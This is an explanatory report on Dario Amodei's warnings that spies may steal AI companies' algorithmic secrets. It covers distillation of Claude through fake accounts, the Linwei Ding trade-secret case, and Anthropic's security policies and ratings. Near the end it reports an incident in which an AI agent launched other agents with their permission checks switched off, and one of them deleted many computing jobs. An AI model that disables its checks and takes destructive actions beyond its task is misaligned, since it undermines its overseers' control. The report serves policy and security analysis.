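# Dario Amodei's warnings about espionage against AI companies' algorithmic secrets

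## What Amodei said about spies and algorithmic secrets

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models. He founded it with colleagues who left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Anthropic is one of a handful of frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Since 2023 Amodei has warned in interviews and essays that foreign states, above all China, may steal what these companies make and know. He gave his most pointed warning on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute.

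Michael Froman, the Council's president, had asked Amodei for the main elements of a plan that Anthropic had just sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Amodei gave three points on security and three on economic opportunity. His first security point was to keep export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to China and some other countries. His second was that the government should continue testing models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. His third was espionage, which he said the two men had not yet discussed.

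In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that "China is known for large-scale industrial espionage" and that Anthropic was taking its own measures against it. Among AI companies' algorithmic secrets, he said, "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code." He was "sure that there are folks trying to steal them" and said "they may be succeeding." He asked for more help from the US government in defending the companies.

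Amodei said outright that China has a reputation for espionage and that people were trying to steal the secrets, but he left open whether any attempt had succeeded. He named no incident or stolen method. He called the people trying to steal the secrets only "folks", though his sentence about China a moment earlier leaves little doubt whom he meant. He also didn't explain what the $100 million measures. It could be the cost of discovering the method, the computing bill it saves, or the price a rival would pay for it. Froman did not return to the point before he opened the floor to questions.

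Amodei's remark is weak evidence on its own that theft has happened, because it is the expectation of a well-placed executive who was asking for government help. The missing details don't count for much against his claim, though, because someone can copy an idea without its owner noticing. Amodei had made this point about security in general in 2023, when he said there may be many attacks nobody knows about, in which thieves take something and silently use it.

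He also did not suggest that DeepSeek, the obvious suspect, had stolen its innovations. The Chinese company had startled Washington in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model. Amodei told the Council that the model fitted the ordinary downward trend in costs, and he credited DeepSeek with the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### Three things to take

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method for training or running AI models that gives better results for the same money. For example, a researcher might find that a small change to the formula for adjusting a model during training produces an equally good model with half the computation. The change might take only three lines of code, and anyone who understands it could take it to a rival from memory. The rival could then use it on every model it trains. But the secret doesn't include a trained model,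 so the rival would still need chips, data and engineers.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the very large file containing them can run the model. A thief who copied Claude's weights to a server abroad would have Claude's abilities straight away, and Anthropic could not switch off the copy. But the thief would not understand how to make the next model. Amodei told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in February 2025 that running a stolen model is "not that difficult". He said building on it is much harder because its makers have tuned it to their own computing cluster. Stolen weights therefore lose value as newer models overtake them, while a good training method can stay useful for several generations.

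Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A company might open thousands of accounts with a rival's chatbot, give it millions of programming problems, and train its own model on the replies. This would copy the rival's abilities without access to its weights or methods. Amodei said on ChinaTalk that distillation breaks the terms of service. In a 2026 post on open-weights models, whose weights the developer publishes, Anthropic estimated that distillation takes far less computation than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but cannot bring them level.

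It also needs a model that outsiders can query. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, observed that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it can do. Among the things China may want, Lohn listed weights, chips, and "the algorithms or tacit knowledge for training", tacit knowledge meaning unwritten practical know-how. Lohn also judged that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently. That is in tension with Amodei's certainty a year earlier, although a limited motive might be enough, since trying to steal a few lines of code worth $100 million would take little effort.

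### The submission to the White House

The plan Froman asked about is a ten-page letter of 6 March 2025, four days before the event. Anthropic (2025) put government testing first, export controls second and the security of AI companies third; Amodei swapped the first two when he spoke. A larger difference is that the letter never mentions algorithmic secrets, and Amodei added the "few lines of code" himself on stage. The letter's security section is about stolen models. Anthropic argues there that a frontier model is the product of computing power that the United States has refused to sell to certain countries, so the theft of even one would give them much of what the chip rules withhold.

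Anthropic made eight requests on security. It asked the administration to:

- set up classified and unclassified channels through which frontier AI companies and the intelligence agencies can share information about threats;
- have the companies and the agencies, including those of the Five Eyes allies (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), monitor what adversaries can do;
- make adversaries' AI development a top priority for intelligence collection;
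- speed up security clearances for people in the industry;
- direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, to write cyber and physical security standards for the computing clusters that train and run AI;
- direct NIST to write standards for confidential computing, which keeps weights and user data encrypted even while a chip is working on them;
- reward better security through the government's purchasing requirements;
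- have the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence study what security highly autonomous models may need.

Most of Anthropic's eight requests would help against hackers who want a large file. Encryption protects weights, and guarded data centres protect the machines that hold them. It is less clear how the requests would protect a secret that one engineer can memorise. Warnings from the intelligence agencies might expose a recruiter, and clearances involve background checks, but Anthropic asked for clearances to make collaboration easier and said nothing about vetting its own staff. Security people use the term "insider threat" for the risk that someone with legitimate access steals from the company or helps others to do so. An insider is the most natural route for the theft Amodei described to the Council, and none of the eight requests deals with that risk directly.

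When the White House published its AI Action Plan that July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's attention to "security coordination" and said that many of its recommendations reflected this submission.

### Secrecy inside the company

Amodei had talked about insiders at more length in August 2023, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how Anthropic had kept its model designs from leaking when competitors had not. Amodei answered that Anthropic limits knowledge of each "compute multiplier", a method that has the same effect as owning more computing hardware, to the people who need it, so very few employees could leak all of them, though more could leak one. He compared this to how intelligence services and resistance cells work. He said Anthropic had introduced the practice over the previous few months and urged other companies to copy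 it.

Patel then asked whether the recipe for a model is like the design of an atomic bomb, which spies could carry off as a blueprint, or closer to a craft. Amodei replied that some of it is "like a one line equation" and some is more complicated. In a company of a thousand people where everybody knows everything, he said, "I guarantee you have a spy." In the Council remark nineteen months later, he repeated the idea that a very small piece of text can be worth a great deal and that somebody inside may pass it on, adding only the price.

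Amodei said Anthropic aimed to make attacking the company cost more than training an equivalent model, but had not reached that point. He said that if a state made stealing Anthropic's model weights its top priority, "they would succeed."

In the same interview, Amodei described an internal memo he had written years earlier on what he called the "big blob of compute", which argued that scale drives progress in AI. He showed it to only a few people, inspired in part by the physicist Leo Szilard, who had kept his early work on nuclear energy quiet. By 2023 Amodei thought nobody would learn anything new from it. An idea worth keeping secret can become common knowledge within a few years without anyone stealing it. Someone who steals algorithmic secrets therefore gains time, which is what matters most in Amodei's wider argument.

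### What a lead is for

He made that argument on ChinaTalk in February 2025. If the United States and China are level, he said, neither can slow down, since each would fear domination by the other and must also worry that the other's systems are unsafe. If the United States is two years ahead, it can spend perhaps six months of that lead making sure its own systems are safe and still stay in front. Export controls suit this purpose better than working faster, because they widen the gap without using up the time needed for safety work.

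Amodei thought state spies could be kept away from the strongest models for two years at most. He said this would be "challenging — quite challenging", but believed it could be done with help from the US government and its counterintelligence services, and from the models themselves, which would get better at cyber defence as they got better at everything else. This is more hopeful than his 2023 answer but does not contradict it, because he had then described what Anthropic could manage alone at that moment, and now described what it might manage with help. Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, objected that the same government had failed to protect its own commerce secretary's emails. Schneider then asked another question, and Amodei answered that one instead.

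How much theft damages the plan depends on what is stolen. If an American company has ten times the computing power of its Chinese rival and methods twice as efficient, its effective advantage is twentyfold. If the rival learns the methods, the advantage falls to tenfold. That is a serious loss, but the company still has more computing power, which helps explain why Amodei ranks export controls above espionage. If the rival steals the weights, the company loses its advantage in that model and keeps only its advantage in building the next one.

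Amodei told the Council that the cost of producing a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. At that pace, a method that halves the cost is equivalent to about six months of progress. The theft of one such method would cancel the six months he wanted to set aside for safety.

This argument assumes that the leader would use its lead to be careful, but American companies also race each other. Amodei answers that a single law can bind all of them, whereas nothing comparable binds the United States and China. His case for guarding the lead therefore depended on legislation that did not exist at the time. He has since complained that policymakers in Washington have largely rejected both the export controls he wants and regulation he considers judicious.

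### From spies to chips and distillation

In January 2026, Amodei returned to the idea of a lead in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling it a "buffer" that democracies can use to build AI more carefully. He proposed creating this buffer by withholding chips and chip-making equipment from autocracies for a few years. He also listed five defences against the use of AI to seize power. The first is refusing to sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centres, and the list does not include protecting AI companies from spies. Anthropic had taken a similar public position a month earlier, when Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

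According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper dated 14 May, Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier by getting round the chip rules, through smuggling and foreign data centres, and by distillation, which involves harvesting the answers of American models through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington stops both. In March 2025 Amodei had used the word "espionage" for people stealing unpublished methods. *2028* uses "systematic industrial espionage" for distillation and does not mention the theft of weights.

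Algorithms have a secondary role in the paper. Anthropic describes them as a multiplier of computing power, not a substitute for it, and says companies with more chips can run more experiments and so discover more methods. If that is right, any single secret seems less decisive than the Council remark implied. A thief short of chips would have to keep stealing as the victim discovered new methods, and so would have a continuing reason to place someone inside the company.

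The post on open-weights models again called for limits on chips and a crackdown on distillation. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, discusses how slowly politics moves compared with AI. According to a reader's comment on the discussion site hackernews4u, the essay's demands include strong security standards to protect model weights.

Over three years, the emphasis has moved from secrets and weights to chips and distillation. Amodei has not withdrawn the earlier warning, and nothing he has published suggests that he thinks the danger has passed. One likely reason for the change is that chip smuggling and distillation are easier to document in a policy paper. A company can see suspicious accounts in its own records and a prosecutor can trace a shipment of smuggled servers, but a theft of secrets may leave no trace. The US government also has tools ready for dealing with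 chips and accounts, but few for stopping people from taking ideas with them in memory.

Amodei's latest proposal would make any theft more damaging. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. His summary of the plan mentions neither chips nor spies, but he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He hoped to gain "an extra year or two". In February 2025 he had said that two years was the largest lead the United States could hope for, and had proposed spending six months of it. In May 2026 Anthropic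 put the actual lead at several months or more. Pacing in his sense does not halt training or technical progress. But if it delayed American models by a year or two and China did not slow down as well, it could use up the whole lead, leaving no margin if secrets were stolen.

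## Whether the claim holds up: the value of a secret and the recorded thefts

If Amodei's $100 million is what a method saves in computing costs, it can be checked with arithmetic, using figures for such savings that he published two months before he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every frontier AI company regularly discovers compute multipliers, which cut the computation needed for a given result by some factor. He said companies frequently find small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and every once in a while a very large one of about 10x.

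Suppose a training run would cost C dollars without the method. A multiplier of m brings the cost down to C/m, so the company saves

C × (1 − 1/m).

A saving of $100 million on a single run then requires a run of this size:

| Multiplier | Cost without the method | Cost with the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | $600 million | $500 million |
| 2x | $200 million | $100 million |
| 10x | about $111 million | about $11 million |

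$100 million was a lot for a single training run of that period. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's best models, at a few tens of millions of dollars. If the run cost $30 million and included one 2x method, that method saved $30 million. But a company can use a method on many runs, and Amodei expected companies to train models costing billions. On a $1 billion run, even a 1.1x multiplier, smaller than any he listed, saves $100 million.

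The formula also applies to inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. Amodei told ChinaTalk that in some weeks Anthropic improves the efficiency of inference by something like 20 percent. One such improvement would save $100 million a year for a company that would otherwise spend $600 million a year on inference.

Amodei wrote that companies put efficiency gains into training smarter models instead of saving the money. A company with $100 million to spend and a method that doubles training efficiency can therefore train a model that would otherwise have cost $200 million.

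If the $100 million is instead the cost of discovering a method, it is harder to estimate. DeepSeek said that training its V3 model cost about $6 million, but it reportedly owned about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which Amodei valued at around $1 billion. He said that both DeepSeek and the American companies use their extra chips largely to develop the ideas behind their models. Someone who steals a finished method avoids paying for the experiments that failed. But the cost of discovering a method is a poor measure of its value, because a researcher might find a 2x method in an afternoon or spend $100 million on one that is soon obsolete.

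A method could be worth much more than $100 million to a rival that cannot freely buy chips. If a 2x method had applied to all of DeepSeek's work, it would have been equivalent to another 50,000 chips. A 1.2x method would have been equivalent to another 10,000, or about $200 million at Amodei's valuation, and export controls made it hard to order that many. These are upper limits, because few methods apply to everything a company does. Still, Amodei's figure of $100 million is believable for a company with a large enough computing budget, even if the few lines of code bring only a modest improvement.

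### How quickly the advantage fades

Amodei estimates that costs fall about fourfold a year. At that rate, ordinary progress matches a multiplier of m after t years, where 4^t = m. A 1.2x method is therefore equivalent to about seven weeks of progress, a 2x method to six months and a 10x method to about 20 months.

The fourfold rate is a guess, as Amodei said. A paper his team published in 2020 put the gain from better algorithms at about 1.68x a year, and at that rate a 2x method is equivalent to 16 months of progress. He thought algorithmic progress had sped up since, and he noted that the older figure left out efficiency and hardware. If his fourfold rate includes better chips, a company that cannot buy those chips will progress more slowly, so a stolen method will save it more time. If progress has sped up since early 2025, a 2x method will save less time. At tenfold a year, it is equivalent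 to less than four months of progress.

These periods measure the size of a head start. The method itself could stay useful for years if it combines well with later ones. The owner loses the advantage when its rivals discover the method themselves, which probably happens often. Amodei expected American companies to soon adopt any of DeepSeek's efficiency innovations that they hadn't already discovered.

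A spy who steals one small method may therefore gain something the rival's own engineers would have found by the next month. But ten methods of 1.2x each would come to about 6x if their effects multiplied fully. That is some 16 months of progress at Amodei's rate, which gives a rival reason to keep someone inside a company for years.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that a stolen model is easy to run but hard to build on. A stolen method is useless until the thief trains or runs a model with it, but it may carry over more easily to the next model. A change to a training formula should work on most clusters, but a trick for moving data between thousands of particular chips may need months of adaptation, and the thief might not know which other parts of the system it depends on.

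Some rivals, such as DeepSeek, probably have the skill to use stolen algorithmic secrets, because they can invent such methods themselves. Amodei credited DeepSeek's engineers with real innovations in the "Key-Value cache", a store of intermediate results that saves a model from repeating work, and in "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text.

### Engineers and intruders

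The best-documented theft is Linwei Ding's. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, Rongshu, and began setting up his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He moved the files onto his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

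The files described Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Most of this is unlike the kind of secret Amodei described, because it fills thousands of pages and a thief would need chip designers and a great deal of hardware to exploit it. The software for coordinating the chips comes closest to an algorithmic secret, because it helps its owner train and run large models.

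In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called Ding's conviction the first for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

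The Justice Department had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai and to evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities, but Chhabria was not persuaded. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria said nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give secrets to anyone in it. Chhabria said the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The Wire China reported that prosecutors had offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the secrets to anybody.

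On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of its funds and partnerships. The department accused them of taking part in or supporting significant theft of American trade secrets (Voice of America, 2026, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*). This accusation against a start-up and its backers does not restore the finding that Ding acted for the Chinese state.

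American companies also accuse each other. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former researcher Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI a month later, but Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her order, in which she found that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time.

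xAI amended its complaint, and Lin dismissed it again in June. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, she said that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. The dismissals left the separate suit against Li undecided.

Lin's second ruling matters more for Amodei's warning than the dispute itself. xAI had objected that OpenAI asked Li about his past projects while hiring him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that Lin called such questions a routine part of hiring and said employers could otherwise face liability whenever they asked about a candidate's earlier work. An engineer who describes a useful training method in a job interview may be breaking a duty to the old employer, but the new employer can learn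 the method without doing anything a court will punish. A foreign company could learn methods the same way by recruiting engineers openly.

An intrusion at OpenAI in early 2023 is closer to what Amodei described, because the hacker took ideas rather than model weights. The New York Times revealed in July 2024 that the hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems and taken details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

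TechSpot reported in October 2026 that the authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, but that assurance does not cover the plans, and perhaps methods, that a recorder in a meeting room would pick up. It is also unclear from the accusation whether the engineer was recording for someone else and, if so, for whom.

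### Copying Claude through its answers

Distillation is the best-measured form of copying, because it passes through the victim's own servers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The numbers of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to each were:

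| Company | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
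| SenseTime | not named | no count |

The September counts cover periods of different lengths, so they aren't a reliable way to rank the companies. They also come only from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest and used the February findings to argue for export controls. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported the September findings as allegations. To explain its confidence, Anthropic said in February that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

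Much of the copying was aimed at Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers. That reasoning helps a rival teach its own model to solve similar problems, but it doesn't reveal how Anthropic trained Claude. Anthropic said that Alibaba also used Claude to help build the practice tasks it trains its models on and to advance its research into model design. These uses came closer to algorithmic secrets, because a company that can put research questions to a strong model may discover useful methods itself and have less need to steal them.

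Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek quietly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, so some secrets also went to Anthropic. The requests from DeepSeek included live passwords for a Russian government database, and one from Moonshot came from a user whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military.

The campaigns are some evidence that these companies had not stolen the weights of the Claude models they were querying. A company that held the weights could run the model on its own chips and would have little reason to maintain thousands of fake accounts. But the campaigns don't show whether the companies had stolen Anthropic's training methods, because a company that knew exactly how Anthropic trains its models would still want millions of worked examples to train on.

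### State theft

None of these cases proves that a state stole an algorithmic secret from a frontier AI company. Ding stole for his own business, and the judge found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government. xAI alleged a theft for the benefit of an American rival. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI and the security start-up Cathedral's later intrusion into Anthropic's business systems are evidence that outsiders can get in. Anthropic blames companies for the distillation campaigns and has not shown that Beijing ordered them.

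States steal technology from private firms. Anthropic's September report describes a group whose methods and targets the company considered consistent with Russian state espionage. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. Anthropic could see this because the group was using Claude. It would not have the same visibility into a spy service that used its own tools against an AI company.

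The lack of a proven case is weak evidence against Amodei for other reasons too. OpenAI kept quiet about its intruder, and any company that discovers a theft has reason to worry about how customers and investors will react to the news. Espionage is also hard to prove. Ding left more than 2,000 pages in a cloud account registered to him, applied to a Chinese government programme and boasted to investors, and the espionage counts still failed. An engineer who had memorised a few lines of code would have left the FBI far less evidence.

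A rough calculation suggests that the silence is only weak evidence against theft. If one theft in ten becomes public, the chance that three thefts would all stay secret is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. Someone weighing three thefts against none should therefore lower the odds of three by only about a quarter. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, and a higher rate would make the silence stronger evidence. The silence doesn't support Amodei either, since we would also expect it if nobody had stolen anything.

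## How well Anthropic protects its own secrets

Public evidence is not enough to determine whether anyone has stolen an algorithmic secret, but Anthropic has published a good deal about how it tries to prevent theft. Its main promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy dating from September 2023 that ties its safety and security measures to the abilities of its models.

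Amodei explained the security side of the policy to ChinaTalk in February 2025. Anthropic was then at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which he called "strong but relatively ordinary" security for a technology company. Security at ASL-3 would stop strong non-state attackers from stealing the models. Security at ASL-4 and ASL-5 would stop states, and he called those levels "very high bars to clear".

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the range of threats the standard covers. ASL-3 had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", the most capable employees whom a state has recruited or coerced. According to the changelog in Anthropic's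 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company now excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for anyone else.

Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat comes from many people using a model without its safeguards. A jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, is more likely to cause that than a theft, so the few employees who could steal a model add little to the danger. This reasoning makes sense for weapons but not for espionage, which takes only one thief and one buyer. ASL-3 would mostly not cover the spies Amodei had described to the Council on Foreign Relations two months earlier, whether they broke in for a determined state or already worked at the company.

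### The policy in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, and the latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, research stronger defences against the best-resourced attackers, and keep central records of all critical development work. Protection against states appears mostly in the industry recommendations. A developer would probably need it once its models could replace scarce experts in creating new biological weapons, or could automate AI research. If Anthropic had a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, it would follow the recommendations and delay development as needed to meet them. It also promises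 to match its competitors' safety measures if all of them adopt strong ones.

The policy no longer defines ASL-4 or ASL-5. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid" and now uses the levels only to describe protections it already has. The change was reasonable, because nobody knows exactly which controls a future model will need. But it means Anthropic can no longer be held to the levels that Amodei had said would stop states.

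The security provisions in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) cover theft of model weights and unauthorised access or changes to models, but the policy does not promise to protect algorithmic secrets. It mentions training methods mainly as information Anthropic may remove from its published risk reports. The policy is about catastrophic risks, and a stolen training method does not cause a catastrophe by itself, though it could help a less careful developer build a dangerous model sooner.

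### Why guarding a file is easier

Suppose a model consists of a trillion numbers of one byte each, which makes a one-terabyte file. If the computing cluster limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief needs nearly 12 days to copy the file, and the defenders have that long to notice. A method that fits in 300 characters would take less than a thousandth of a second to send over the same connection, and the thief wouldn't need the connection if an employee could remember the method.

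A limit on outgoing data is one of ten controls on weights that Anthropic listed in its risk report of August 2026. A security blogger's reading of that report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also mentions:

- a second person's approval before anyone can access weights;
- lists of approved software;
- hardware security keys;
- hourly checks on the identity of people with privileged cloud accounts;
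- networks divided into separate zones.

Anthropic blacked out caveats to six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how strong the protection really is.

Several of these controls also protect methods from hackers. A hacker who wants Anthropic's training code must get into a laptop or a server, and hardware keys and approved software make that harder. These controls do much less to stop a researcher who understands a method from describing it to a friend at another company.

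### Keeping methods to a few people

Anthropic can reduce that danger by limiting how many people know each method. Suppose everyone who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak that year is about 1 percent if ten people know the secret, 18 percent if 200 do, and 63 percent if 1,000 do. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and a spy service would look for the person most likely to talk.

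Amodei said in 2023 that Anthropic already restricted knowledge of its compute multipliers in this way. In October 2024 Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 security, which had several levels of clearance for access to sensitive material, "including training techniques and hyperparameters". Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose for a training run, such as how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of data. That passage is Anthropic's clearest written statement that its security plans cover methods as well as weights, but Anthropic called the plans non-binding.

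Anthropic seems to have introduced clearances. Its current Responsible Scaling Policy refers to "regular-clearance" employees. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising all of them the full text of its risk reports and now promises it to at least 200 employees, because some information may need tighter restriction as the company grows. But all full-time employees, including any spy among them, can still read the complete Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out Anthropic's safety and security goals. The complete version includes parts that Anthropic removes from the public one to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences.

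Tighter restrictions would slow research. A scientist who doesn't know about another team's method can't combine it with their own, and may spend months rediscovering it. The most valuable methods are also the hardest to limit to a few people, because a company gets the full benefit only by using them in every model it trains.

Vetting is another way to reduce the risk from insiders. The 2024 plans included teaching employees about insider threats and encouraging them to report concerns. Neither those plans nor the current RSP and roadmap mention background checks, although Anthropic may run them without saying so. Amodei told ChinaTalk that his concern was authoritarian governments, not Chinese people, and that Anthropic welcomed talent from around the world. Excluding whole nationalities would therefore go against his stated view and deprive the company of good researchers.

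Anthropic also said it would carry out counterintelligence by searching its offices for listening devices, setting traps such as fake model weights, and monitoring who opened weights and other valuable intellectual property. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have AI examine its development records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI models. Such a system might flag an engineer opening files unrelated to their job, but it would not detect secrets shared in a restaurant conversation.

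The August risk report describes a case that this monitoring missed. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic noticed only because of the deletions, so it might not have noticed if the agent had copied a short file instead. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

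### What outside reviewers found

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out five security levels for AI companies in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop from stealing its weights.

| RAND level | Attackers a company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
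| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND's third security level (SL3) and Anthropic's ASL-3 are different standards despite their similar names. SL3 covers threats from insiders, but ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

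On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, gave a similar assessment on the record. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her saying the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what they need against China.

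Neither account identifies the reviewers, so their rating would be weak evidence on its own. But it is consistent with Rosen's judgement and with what Anthropic has admitted. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier AI company could yet stop such attackers. It is therefore reasonable to believe that a capable state could steal Claude's weights if it tried hard enough.

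The RAND scale measures how well a company protects its weights, not its methods. A low rating still suggests that the methods are vulnerable, because a state that can reach heavily guarded weights can probably read researchers' messages too. A high rating would be only mildly reassuring, since a company could keep its weights in an isolated, guarded data centre while hundreds of employees knew how it had trained the model.

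Rosen said better security would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what employees can see. Restricting what employees can see would do the most to protect algorithmic secrets. She acknowledged that these measures could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, was less sympathetic, saying the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

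Anthropic has been testing how much using isolated networks would slow its work. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks would be practical within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security practices and was running work in them to measure how much productivity it lost. It had put less effort into the physical security that a real isolated site would need. It planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon.

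### Leaks and a break-in

Some of Anthropic's information leaked in 2026 without any attack on its most protected systems. In late March, according to *The Zero-Day Monster*, a misconfigured content management system exposed internal documents about Mythos, an unannounced model. The same month, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. *The Safety Company Keeps Leaking* (2026) counts this as the second leak of that code.

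Claude Code is the software that connects Claude to a programmer's files and tools. A rival can learn from its source code how Anthropic gets useful work out of Claude, which is close to an algorithmic secret about running models. The code doesn't contain Claude's weights or its training recipe. But once other people have read the code, Anthropic can't make what they learned secret again.

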